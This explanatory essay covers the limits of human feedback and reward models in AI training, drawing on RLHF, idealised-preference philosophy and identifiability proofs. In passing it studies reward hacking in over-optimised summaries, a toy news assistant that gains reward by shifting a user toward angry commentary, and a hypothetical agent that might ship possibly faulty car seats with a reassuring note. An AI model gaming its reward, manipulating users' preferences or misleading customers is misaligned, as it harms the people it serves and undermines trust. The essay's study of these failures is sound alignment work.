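# Whether human feedback can capture what people want in unfamiliar situations and at civilisational scale

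## Human feedback, reward models and what people want

Developers train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections or approval that people give to the systems' outputs. They use this feedback as a proxy for what people want, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers disagree about how well the proxy works when a system meets cases that nobody judged, or acts on a scale that nobody had in mind while judging.

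In a hypothetical case, a contractor reads a shopkeeper's question about how to tell customers that their orders will arrive late, along with two answers from a chatbot. One answer admits that the shop ordered too little stock. The contractor clicks on the other, which is warmer and blames "high demand". The developer uses this click and many thousands like it to build software that predicts which answers people will pick, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Later the developer sells a version of the same model as an agent, which carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. One night the agent is handling orders for a shop that sells children's car seats when the manufacturer emails that a buckle in one batch may be faulty. The agent can stop the shipments and warn customers, leave the matter until the owner wakes up, or send the seats out with a reassuring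 note. No contractor ever compared these options, but the agent still takes one of them, guided by dispositions that the clicks helped to form.

The agents in this story are close to current products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, described one such product, dots, as an assistant with its own cloud computer and browser that keeps working while its user is not watching.

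### From clicks to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a system to score highly on a model fitted to human comparisons. A well-documented example is InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts.

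A language model can produce several different answers to one prompt because it samples from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text. Labellers next ranked between four and nine such answers at a time, and the resulting dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains six and a ranking of nine contains 36. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which left more than a quarter of the judgements in dispute. Ouyang and colleagues call this agreement quite high for so complex a task, and it is similar to the agreement among researchers on an earlier summarising project.

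From the rankings the researchers fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the clicks:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores, which turns any gap, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the warm answer to the shopkeeper at 1.8 and the blunt one at 0.7. The gap is 1.1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that about three in four raters will pick the warm answer. A gap of zero would give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 would give 90%.

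Fitting works by penalising bad predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. It is 0.29 if the rater picks the warm answer and 1.39 if the rater picks the blunt one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty over all comparisons, which raises the scores of answers that tend to win and lowers those of answers that tend to lose.

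The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.7 would give the same prediction, so a score of 1.8 shows only how an answer compares with others, not whether it is good. The gap also doesn't show why raters' choices are split. A gap of 1.1 could mean that every rater picks the warm answer three times out of four, or that three quarters of raters always pick it and the rest never do.

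### Training against the score, and holding it back

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the labellers. The system being trained is now called the policy, meaning its rule for choosing an output or action in each situation. InstructGPT's policy answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changed the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each exchange ended with the score, so training took no account of what happened afterwards to the person who had asked the question.

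Developers usually limit how far the policy can move in pursuit of a higher score by subtracting a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become than it was under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. For example, an answer that has gone from a 1% chance to a 20% chance is 20 times more likely, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the developer sets the weight of the penalty at 0.1, that answer needs about 0.3 points of extra reward to offset the penalty.

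An earlier OpenAI project shows why the penalty is needed. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained models on them. OpenAI's own account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that as the researchers gradually loosened the penalty, labellers judged the summaries to be better up to a point and then worse, even though the policy was still being optimised for a higher score. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in abuse. No sensible labeller would have picked it, but the reward model had learned from a narrow range of ordinary summaries, which hadn't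 taught it to give this one a low score.

In the same project, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length allowed. This problem was milder and had a different cause, since the reward model had correctly learned what labellers preferred. When OpenAI corrected for length, its larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than length, but the rest did not serve well those readers who wanted a short summary.

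The method works well within the range of cases it covers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not peculiar to the contractors who supplied the data. But both groups came from the same two hiring platforms, and more than 96% of the prompt data was in English.

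### Where human judgement enters now

Since 2022, comparisons by people have become one of several sources of training feedback. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey the alternatives in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, without a person checking each attempt. Where no exact answer exists, developers use learned reward models, written marking schemes, or other language models as judges. Yang and colleagues point out that scores from learned models and AI judges "remain proxies for the intended objective", meaning measurable stand-ins for what someone wants. People still express their intent earlier in the process, when they choose objectives, starting data, tools, practice environments and safety limits, and again later, when they audit the results.

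Written principles are another way to convey what people want. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an AI judge guided by such principles in an early method called Constitutional AI. According to Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, the model received no human data on harmlessness, though people had chosen the principles, drawing on documents such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights. *Claude's Constitution*, the current text, written by Askell, Carlsmith and several colleagues, "plays a crucial role" in training. It argues that rules often fail to anticipate new situations, whereas good judgement can adapt to them but is less predictable. Relying on judgement is a bet, and the document concedes that Claude might not always behave as intended.

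Developers still use paid raters. Anthropic's published report on its Claude Opus 4.8 model, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, mentions workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the equivalent report for a newer Claude model, found no meaningful differences in the summary of how the company trains its models. The car-seat agent, if built today, would therefore get its dispositions from some clicks, some principles, some verdicts from AI judges and a great many tasks with an automatic check. An automatic check can establish that the orders went out on time, but somebody has to have decided elsewhere in the process whether they should have gone out.

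### What a click is supposed to stand for

"What people want" covers at least three things, which can conflict within one person. Suppose a 58-year-old nurse asks a chatbot, at the end of a bad night shift, what to do about the job, and of two answers picks the one that recommends resigning now. That is an expressed preference, meaning what a person chooses or says when asked, under the conditions of asking. Given a week to think and a clear statement of the pension, the nurse would decide to stay on nights for two more years, because the extra pay would put a daughter through college. That is a considered preference, meaning what a person would want after adequate information and reflection. The third thing is what is good for the person. If night work is damaging the nurse's heart, that may be moving to day shifts at once, even if the nurse knows about the damage and accepts it for the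 daughter's sake.

Some philosophers would deny that the third sense is separate, because they think what is good for a person is whatever that person would want for themselves if fully informed. But even these philosophers need to distinguish the nurse's wish for the daughter from the nurse's own welfare, so the example still partly holds.

RLHF records the preferences people express when they are paid to compare texts on a screen. Psychologists have evidence that people often construct a preference on the spot when a question calls for one. The labeller is also usually not the person who wrote the prompt. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to prompts that customers had sent in, so their choices were partly guesses about what a stranger would want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly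 the labellers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

Developers still aim for more than the click. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and ask for care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which include both what the nurse would prefer on reflection and what is good for the nurse. If the two conflict, someone has to choose between them, and no amount of comparison data can determine how. OpenAI similarly wrote of its work on summaries that the method can train a model towards a well-defined behaviour but is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be".

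### Unfamiliar cases and three kinds of scale

A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the data that a model was trained on or that people gave feedback on. The distribution is the range of cases in that data and how often each kind occurs. A case can be more or less out of distribution, and this can happen in two ways. A new situation can arise, as with the email about the buckle, or training can push a policy into producing outputs unlike any the raters saw, as with the strange summary of an ordinary post about gymnastics.

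Models trained on human feedback sometimes perform well outside their training distribution. OpenAI took models that had learned from feedback on summaries of Reddit posts and applied them, with no further training, to news articles more than twice as long and written in a very different style. After controlling for length, labellers rated the larger model's summaries above the human-written ones that came with the articles. InstructGPT likewise followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its feedback data. These results are the best early evidence that a system can learn something more general than the examples it was trained on. However, the summarising models had already read news articles before any feedback began, and a labeller could read each new summary and tell whether it was good. An agent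 making a consequential decision at night may be in a situation unlike anything in its earlier training, and there may be nobody who can tell whether its decision is good.

Scale raises separate difficulties, and the word covers several distinct things. One is the capability of the system. As tasks approach or pass the level of human experts, raters may need help from other models even to find the errors, as Yang and colleagues note. A proof that only a few specialists can follow poses this problem even if it affects nobody else.

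Another is the number of people affected. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. At that size, a model behaviour that harms one user in a million in a given week harms 1,200 people that week, and they may have little in common with the raters. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI conceded in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that matching the average labeller may be the wrong aim, and that when a text especially affects a minority, that group's preferences should weigh more. Most requests are presumably mundane. If a bad recipe reaches millions of kitchens, the problem is only its reach, since any cook could have judged it.

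Some options have no precedent. A government might ask an AI system to compare plans for introducing a drug that doubles the human lifespan, or to draft a constitution for a settlement on another planet. Raters could choose between the answers, but nobody has lived with the results of such decisions, and the people they would affect most may not have been born.

A system trained on human feedback can therefore fail to do what people want in two ways. First, the feedback may not reflect what the person wants. The contractor who preferred "high demand" may have been rewarding a pleasant tone, and might on reflection have wanted the shop to tell the truth. Second, even if the feedback is accurate, the score learned from it may not extend to new cases, so that a fair judgement about late parcels becomes a bad rule about faulty buckles.

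## Do people have wants about situations nobody has faced?

The owner of the car-seat shop has never considered what an agent should do if an email about a faulty buckle arrives at two in the morning. It still seems right to say that the owner wants the shipments stopped, because the owner would say so at once if someone woke them and read out the email. This want is like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped, since both are a matter of what would happen under certain conditions. If every want about a new situation were like this, there would at least be a fact about what people want in new cases for feedback on old cases to capture.

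Suppose someone asks the same owner what constitution a settlement on another planet should have. The owner might favour one design on Monday and the opposite on Thursday, after reading a book about Icelandic history. The owner may have a settled want behind both answers that enough thought would uncover. Or the owner may not want anything in particular yet, in which case a reward model that predicts the owner's answer is predicting something closer to a mood than a want. Philosophers have argued over a version of this problem for decades, mostly while trying to explain what makes something good for a person.

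### What a better-informed self would want

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make things worse and water would help. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), summarising the case, stresses that these facts hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants, and that Lonnie can learn them from experience. Railton aims to explain what is good for Lonnie without appealing to any value outside Lonnie's own psychology. He imagines an improved Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie's good consists of whatever this improved Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to pursue.

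The improved self is an adviser here, and Lonnie shouldn't simply copy its wants. A Lonnie who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but would want the ordinary Lonnie to carry one.

David Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* applies a similar idea to value in general. It defines a value as something we would be inclined to value in ideal circumstances, which means when imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away does not value them. Lewis also asks who "we" are, and his definition does not guarantee that everyone would value the same things.

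Philosophers call theories like Railton's full-information accounts. If one of them is right, a person can have a want about an unprecedented case without knowing it, and feedback is evidence about that want roughly as symptoms are evidence about an illness.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the idea as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The argument starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and "ground zero" for the person's actual decision. A rater's click would be a decision of this second kind.

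The proposal is to act on humanity's volition as it would be under four conditions. The first, that we *knew more*, covers Fred and the diamond. The second, that we *thought faster*, covers someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. The third, that we *were more the people we wished we were*, covers desires that people would disown. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others, but he actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the killing, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. The fourth, that we *had grown up farther together*, requires a model of how people influence one another, because nobody forms their views alone.

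Two more conditions deal with disagreement. The system should act only where the extrapolation *converges rather than diverges*. If humanity's later views depend on decisions it hasn't made yet, the system should leave the options open and wait. It should also act only where wishes *cohere rather than interfere*. In Yudkowsky's account, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a minor, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The last two conditions apply the method to itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means counting only the desires a person would want counted, and *interpreted as we wish that interpreted* lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

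Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can be shaky. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three should weaken a call for positive action more than they weaken a warning. If an unimaginably long extrapolation showed that we would probably come to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow today, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it might be a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. When the confusion grows too great, the system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

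Reward models like the one used to train InstructGPT give every answer a score, even when the people concerned have no settled view on the question.

### Which better self?

Full information about a life presumably includes what it is like to live it, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. Suppose an adviser has to compare forty years as a monk with forty years as a touring musician. If the adviser lives one life after the other, memories of the first change the second, because a monk who remembers forty years of touring does not have the same experience as one who entered the monastery at 18. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, the adviser has several verdicts formed from different points of view, and no neutral point of view from which to weigh them.

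Connie Rosati, another philosopher, added two objections in an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that people may have no reason to care what the adviser recommends, because the adviser's personality can differ from theirs. For example, if someone freely points out friends' failures, the adviser can understand how the friends feel only by having empathy that this person lacks. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because a chocolate-obsessed double would. The second objection is that the adviser may not be a possible person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity would be too changeable to have an independent personality and prefer either.

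In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) takes the problem further, while still treating some version of the idealising view as a best guess. Carlsmith, who later helped to write Claude's constitution, imagines a fully informed self with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can grasp, and insists that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe is wise or the idealisation has produced a mind alien to his own.

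More ordinary examples raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors reliably turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns this before opening it. The altruist would see the novel as brainwashing before reading it and as an insight afterwards. What the person "really" wants can therefore depend on whether the ideal process of reflection includes the novel, and might also depend on the order in which they read it and other books.

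Some routes must be better than others, since a bang on the head can also change someone's values. Carlsmith tries three ways of picking the right one:

- Facts alone don't determine how much weight a person should give to intuition against theory, or why a calm hour is a better time to judge than a passionate one.
- The person's current attitudes towards reflection may conflict, and relying on them makes those attitudes immune from criticism.
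- The attitudes of an idealised self lead in a circle, as if a group divided over voting procedures had to settle the matter by using the best procedure.

A person's later approval of the process that changed them does little to justify it, because a successfully brainwashed person may approve too. Choosing which process to use is already a value judgement. Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2004. He conceded that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, and was content so long as the result was a nice place to live.

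One defender, Norlin, points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require *full* information. An account that asks what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing may avoid them. This seems right, and it is enough for the shop owner, who lacks one fact about a buckle. It helps less with a drug that doubles the human lifespan, because the missing knowledge is what such lives would be like. Another defender, Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting personal ideals as part of a person's motivation. A tactless person who would like to be kinder then has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser, but one without that ideal still doesn't.

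A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests going in small steps, with people at each step approving the next. People might start with a version of themselves who no longer had to worry about extinction, and trust that version to decide how to continue. Carlsmith agrees this is reasonable. The commenter admits that even the early steps involve values, and that the easy improvements soon run out.

The most persuasive reply, also in Carlsmith's essay, is to accept some indeterminacy. Baldness has no exact boundary, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, a person's possible better selves may disagree about a lot and still all have no wish to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. On this view, there is a fact about what the shop owner wants done with the buckles, because every remotely plausible better self would give the same answer, but for the planetary constitution there may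 only be facts about what to rule out.

When different ways of reflecting lead people to different conclusions, Carlsmith thinks they have to choose which version of themselves to trust, and that the choice partly creates their values. If he is right, a rater who answers such a question is making a decision rather than reporting a want they already had. A developer who treats the answer as a measurement will record that decision without anyone realising the rater made one.

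### Theories that agree until the stakes are extreme

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a reason to expect measures that usually agree to diverge in extreme cases. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, so "strong" is a useful word, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when researchers ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

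Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't determine which feature of these lives the word refers to. Two children could give the same answers to 99.9% of questions and never discover that they had learned different concepts.

Something similar can happen with three theories of what makes a life go well: pleasure, satisfied desire and achievement. In ordinary life, mostly the same things count as good under all three. A steady job, close friends and evenings playing in an orchestra are enjoyable, most people who have them wanted them, and they lead to worthwhile achievements. The invented scores below compare such a life with a lonely, idle one, and with three futures that only a very powerful technology could bring about.

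| Life | Pleasure | Satisfied desire | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, friends and orchestra | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lonely and idle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Permanent drug-like bliss | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Minds redesigned to want only tea and a warm room | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Joyless, driven brilliance | 0 | 5 | 50 |

A reward model might add up the three columns with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It would score the two ordinary lives at 7 and 3, as would a model with any other weights that sum to 1, so these models could not be told apart by any number of comparisons between such lives. With these weights, bliss gets 26.5 and driven brilliance 11.5. Swapping the weights on pleasure and achievement swaps the two scores. A third model, which scores each life by its lowest column, would fit the ordinary comparisons equally well and give all three futures zero.

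Alexander thinks "tails coming apart" may be too mild a description of how moral theories diverge. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a utilitarian theory might recommend a universe of nervous tissue in euphoria, which a religious believer would consider an abomination. He compares moral theories instead to the lines on the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map. Any line will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but beyond that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander also sees this conflict within a single person, who thinks of morality as following all the lines at once and is repelled by any destination that lies on only one.

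That last point helps a defender of feedback. If people want pleasure, satisfied desire and achievement together, the lowest-column model comes closer to their wants than either weighted sum, and it would favour a future in which all three rose to 20. A reader of Alexander's post similarly suggested sticking to outcomes that at least a few moral systems approve of. Another replied that this is good advice for everyone alive, because nobody has the power to carry out extreme choices, but that the trouble starts with a being that does. A developer can't tell which model is right from comparisons of ordinary lives, so someone has to ask about the extremes and then decide how far to trust the answers. There is a separate dispute about how much would be lost by getting the weights slightly wrong.

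### When the concepts themselves give way

The table relied on "pleasure" and "achievement" still meaning something in the new futures. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers a system that defines its goal in terms of its model of the world, then replaces that model with a better one. The new model may contain nothing that corresponds to the old terms, in which case the system can't plan towards its goal.

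De Blanc explores a mathematical repair. It matches each state in the new model to states in the old one, with probabilities chosen to make the two models behave as alike as possible. The value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the old model had only "alive", worth 1, and "dead", worth 0, and the new one includes a person whose brain is frozen but who might be revived. If the method matches that state to "alive" with probability 30% and to "dead" with probability 70%, the state is worth 0.3.

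The repair lets the system keep working, but it matches states by how they behave, which may have little to do with why anyone cared about them. A family deciding whether to keep paying for the freezer would want to know whether what is in it is still their mother, and it is unclear what an answer of 0.3 would mean.

People have been through smaller crises of this kind. Mechanical ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and the old concept of death didn't settle whether these patients were dead. Doctors and legislators had to decide, partly by asking what the concept was for. A defender of idealisation can say they were working out what people had wanted from the concept all along. It is at least as plausible that they made a choice, and that a different choice would also have been faithful to the old concept.

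### Wants that the system changes

The discussion so far has treated a person's wants as fixed. But preferences can shift even with the wording of a question, and an assistant that talks to someone every day for years may change them much more. A standard mathematical model of sequential decisions has states, actions that change the states, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change too, so that an action can alter both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

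In a toy example, a news assistant supplies either local reporting or angry commentary each week for ten weeks. The user at first scores local reporting 5 and angry commentary 2, but after one week of angry commentary scores local reporting 1 and angry commentary 9. If the assistant adds up the scores the user gives at the time, ten weeks of local reporting total 50 and ten weeks of angry commentary total 83 (2 for the first week and 9 for each of the other nine), so the assistant does better by changing the user. The same ten weeks of angry commentary would total only 20 by the user's original tastes, but 90 by the tastes the user ends up with.

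Carroll and colleagues show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing users' preferences, even if nobody intends it. Shortening the period over which the system adds up reward helps somewhat. InstructGPT's training counted reward only within a single exchange, so it gave the model little incentive to influence a user over months. That period is harder to shorten for an agent with ongoing responsibilities.

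Yudkowsky's essay has a good counterexample to the view that the original self should decide, in which an American of 1800 sees the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery had been wise if it led there. A system that followed the wants of 1800 would have tried to prevent much of what people now count as moral progress. But if it instead followed whichever wants came last, it would have no reason to avoid manufacturing them.

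One compromise is to allow a course of action only if every self involved would judge it at least as good as what would have happened without the system. This rules out the angry commentary if the user would otherwise have had a decent newspaper. It also rules out helping a smoker to quit if the smoking self resents the help, even if the later self would be grateful. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the target and find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. This doesn't prove that no other definition would do better. But Carlsmith met the same difficulty, which is that choosing which self's judgement counts means taking a position on what matters.

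### Roles and norms instead of preferences

One response is to aim at something other than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for this on the grounds that a preference leaves out most of the meaning of a value. For example, someone may prefer returning a lost wallet to keeping it out of honesty or out of fear of the police. The preference doesn't reveal which, and the two reasons lead to different behaviour when nobody is watching.

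They also doubt that people's values always fit on one scale. The nurse who has to choose between doing night work to pay a daughter's college fees and avoiding heart damage may find neither option better. If the options were exactly equal, an extra £50 a month for night work should decide it, but it probably wouldn't. A reward model still gives each option a number, so one must score higher or the two must tie.

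The proposed alternative is to align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. An agent that handles a shop's orders would then behave as a conscientious employee should. Such an employee wouldn't ship a child's car seat after a warning about its buckle, and doesn't need a theory of the owner's idealised desires to know that. The standard also protects the children, whose preferences nobody collected, even if the owner doesn't care about their safety. Different systems could serve people with very different aims, as lawyers and librarians do, without anyone combining all human wants into one ranking.

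A defender of preferences can answer that norms need a justification, most likely that people would, on reflection, prefer to live under them. Some norms kept women out of professions, and critics of those norms could appeal to what women wanted. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a fair negotiation would have rejected such norms, they need an account of what people would agree to under fair conditions, which is another idealisation with its own choice of route. The defender can also stop ranking every option on a single scale. Economists and philosophers can represent incomplete preferences, for instance with a set of scoring functions that ranks one option above another only when every function scores it higher. The nurse's dilemma then correctly gets no ranking.

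Roles still have one advantage despite this reply. A good adviser to the founders of a settlement on another planet can set out the options, point to the choices that would be hard to reverse and refuse to rig the decision without knowing which constitution is best. But the role was designed for human advisers, who can give a limited amount of advice to a limited number of people. And most of the people who will live under the constitution couldn't help negotiate the role's standards, because they haven't been born.

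## Proofs about what feedback can and cannot reveal

Even if the owner of the car-seat shop has a settled want about every case that could arise, a developer might not be able to learn those wants from the owner's feedback. Real feedback is scarce and noisy, so a failure to learn them might only mean that the developer should collect more. Several researchers have therefore studied what unlimited feedback would reveal. Their proofs are highly idealised, but they help to separate the problems that more data would fix from those it wouldn't.

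### The best case

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate an encouraging result by Skalse and colleagues. It assumes that a rater sees everything that matters about two courses of events and chooses between them exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The rater's choice probabilities then determine the value of every course of events, apart from an unknown constant added to all of them. This works because anyone can run the formula backwards:

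r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the rater picks A. If the rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the gap between A and B is 1.1. If the rater picks B over C 90% of the time, the gap between B and C is 2.2, so A must be 3.3 above C even if nobody has compared them. The unknown constant doesn't affect which option is best, because it adds the same amount to every option.

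In an unfamiliar situation, nobody has compared the options before. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out when comparisons of old texts determine preferences between new ones. They assume that a limited set of features, such as length, tone and accuracy, accounts for everything raters care about, and that the data includes every combination of these features. Any new text then has a combination of features that raters have already judged. But suppose that in every pair the contractor saw, the warmer answer also blamed "high demand". No number of such pairs would reveal whether contractors like warmth or excuses. A developer could fix this by writing some warm answers that admit the mistake.

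Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume that no unrecorded trait of the raters affects both which texts they see and which they like. Medical experts who write their own prompts tend to get answers full of jargon, and may like the jargon. A model trained on their ratings could wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon in medical answers. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning prompts at random or recording who the raters are. Features that no rated text contains are much harder to deal with, and these might include some aspects of life with a doubled lifespan.

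### When nobody knows how people make mistakes

The best case assumes a known link between what people value and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to work out R.

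A man sets his alarm for six every night, says he will go for a run, and switches the alarm off every morning. A reward function R gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Three very different accounts fit his behaviour perfectly.

| How he chooses | What he values | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the action with the highest reward | R, so he wants to stay in bed | Buy thicker curtains |
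| He takes the action with the lowest reward | −R, so he would rather be running | Get him out of bed |
| His behaviour is built in, whatever the reward | Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to him |

In symbols, p(R), (−p)(−R) and p_π(0) all equal π. The planner −p minimises whatever p maximises, and p_π produces π from any reward function. The theorem follows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial.

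Watching the man for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation, including new ones. Asking him wouldn't settle the matter either, because saying "I want to run" is also behaviour. If he always acts against his own values, saying it could be one more self-defeating act.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities that arise even when people choose optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves behaviour unchanged, which is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that when the decision rule is known, behaviour determines the reward function except for one kind of adjustment, called potential shaping. This adjustment assigns a number to every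 situation. It then adds to the reward for each action the current situation's number minus the average number for the situation that follows, discounted at the same rate as the person's future rewards. Under the usual assumptions, these additions cancel out over a whole course of events, apart from the starting situation's number, so they don't change which policy is best.

Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a sensible account of a person's values from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any account that fits the man contains enough information to compute his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Suppose that program is a million characters long. Each account in the table needs only that program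 plus a few lines to maximise, minimise or ignore the reward, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so an account and its opposite are almost equally simple.

The sensible account of this man may be that he wants to run but gives in to sleepiness at six. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account like this is longer than the ones in the table, because it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of those people would have to include that difference. The claim about length is a conjecture, unlike the proof that simplicity can't distinguish an account from its opposite. Both depend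 on writing the programs in a reasonable language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost compared with the best available policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

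Hardly anyone would believe that the man always does the opposite of what he wants. People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many such judgements, but someone still has to decide which of them it should rely on.

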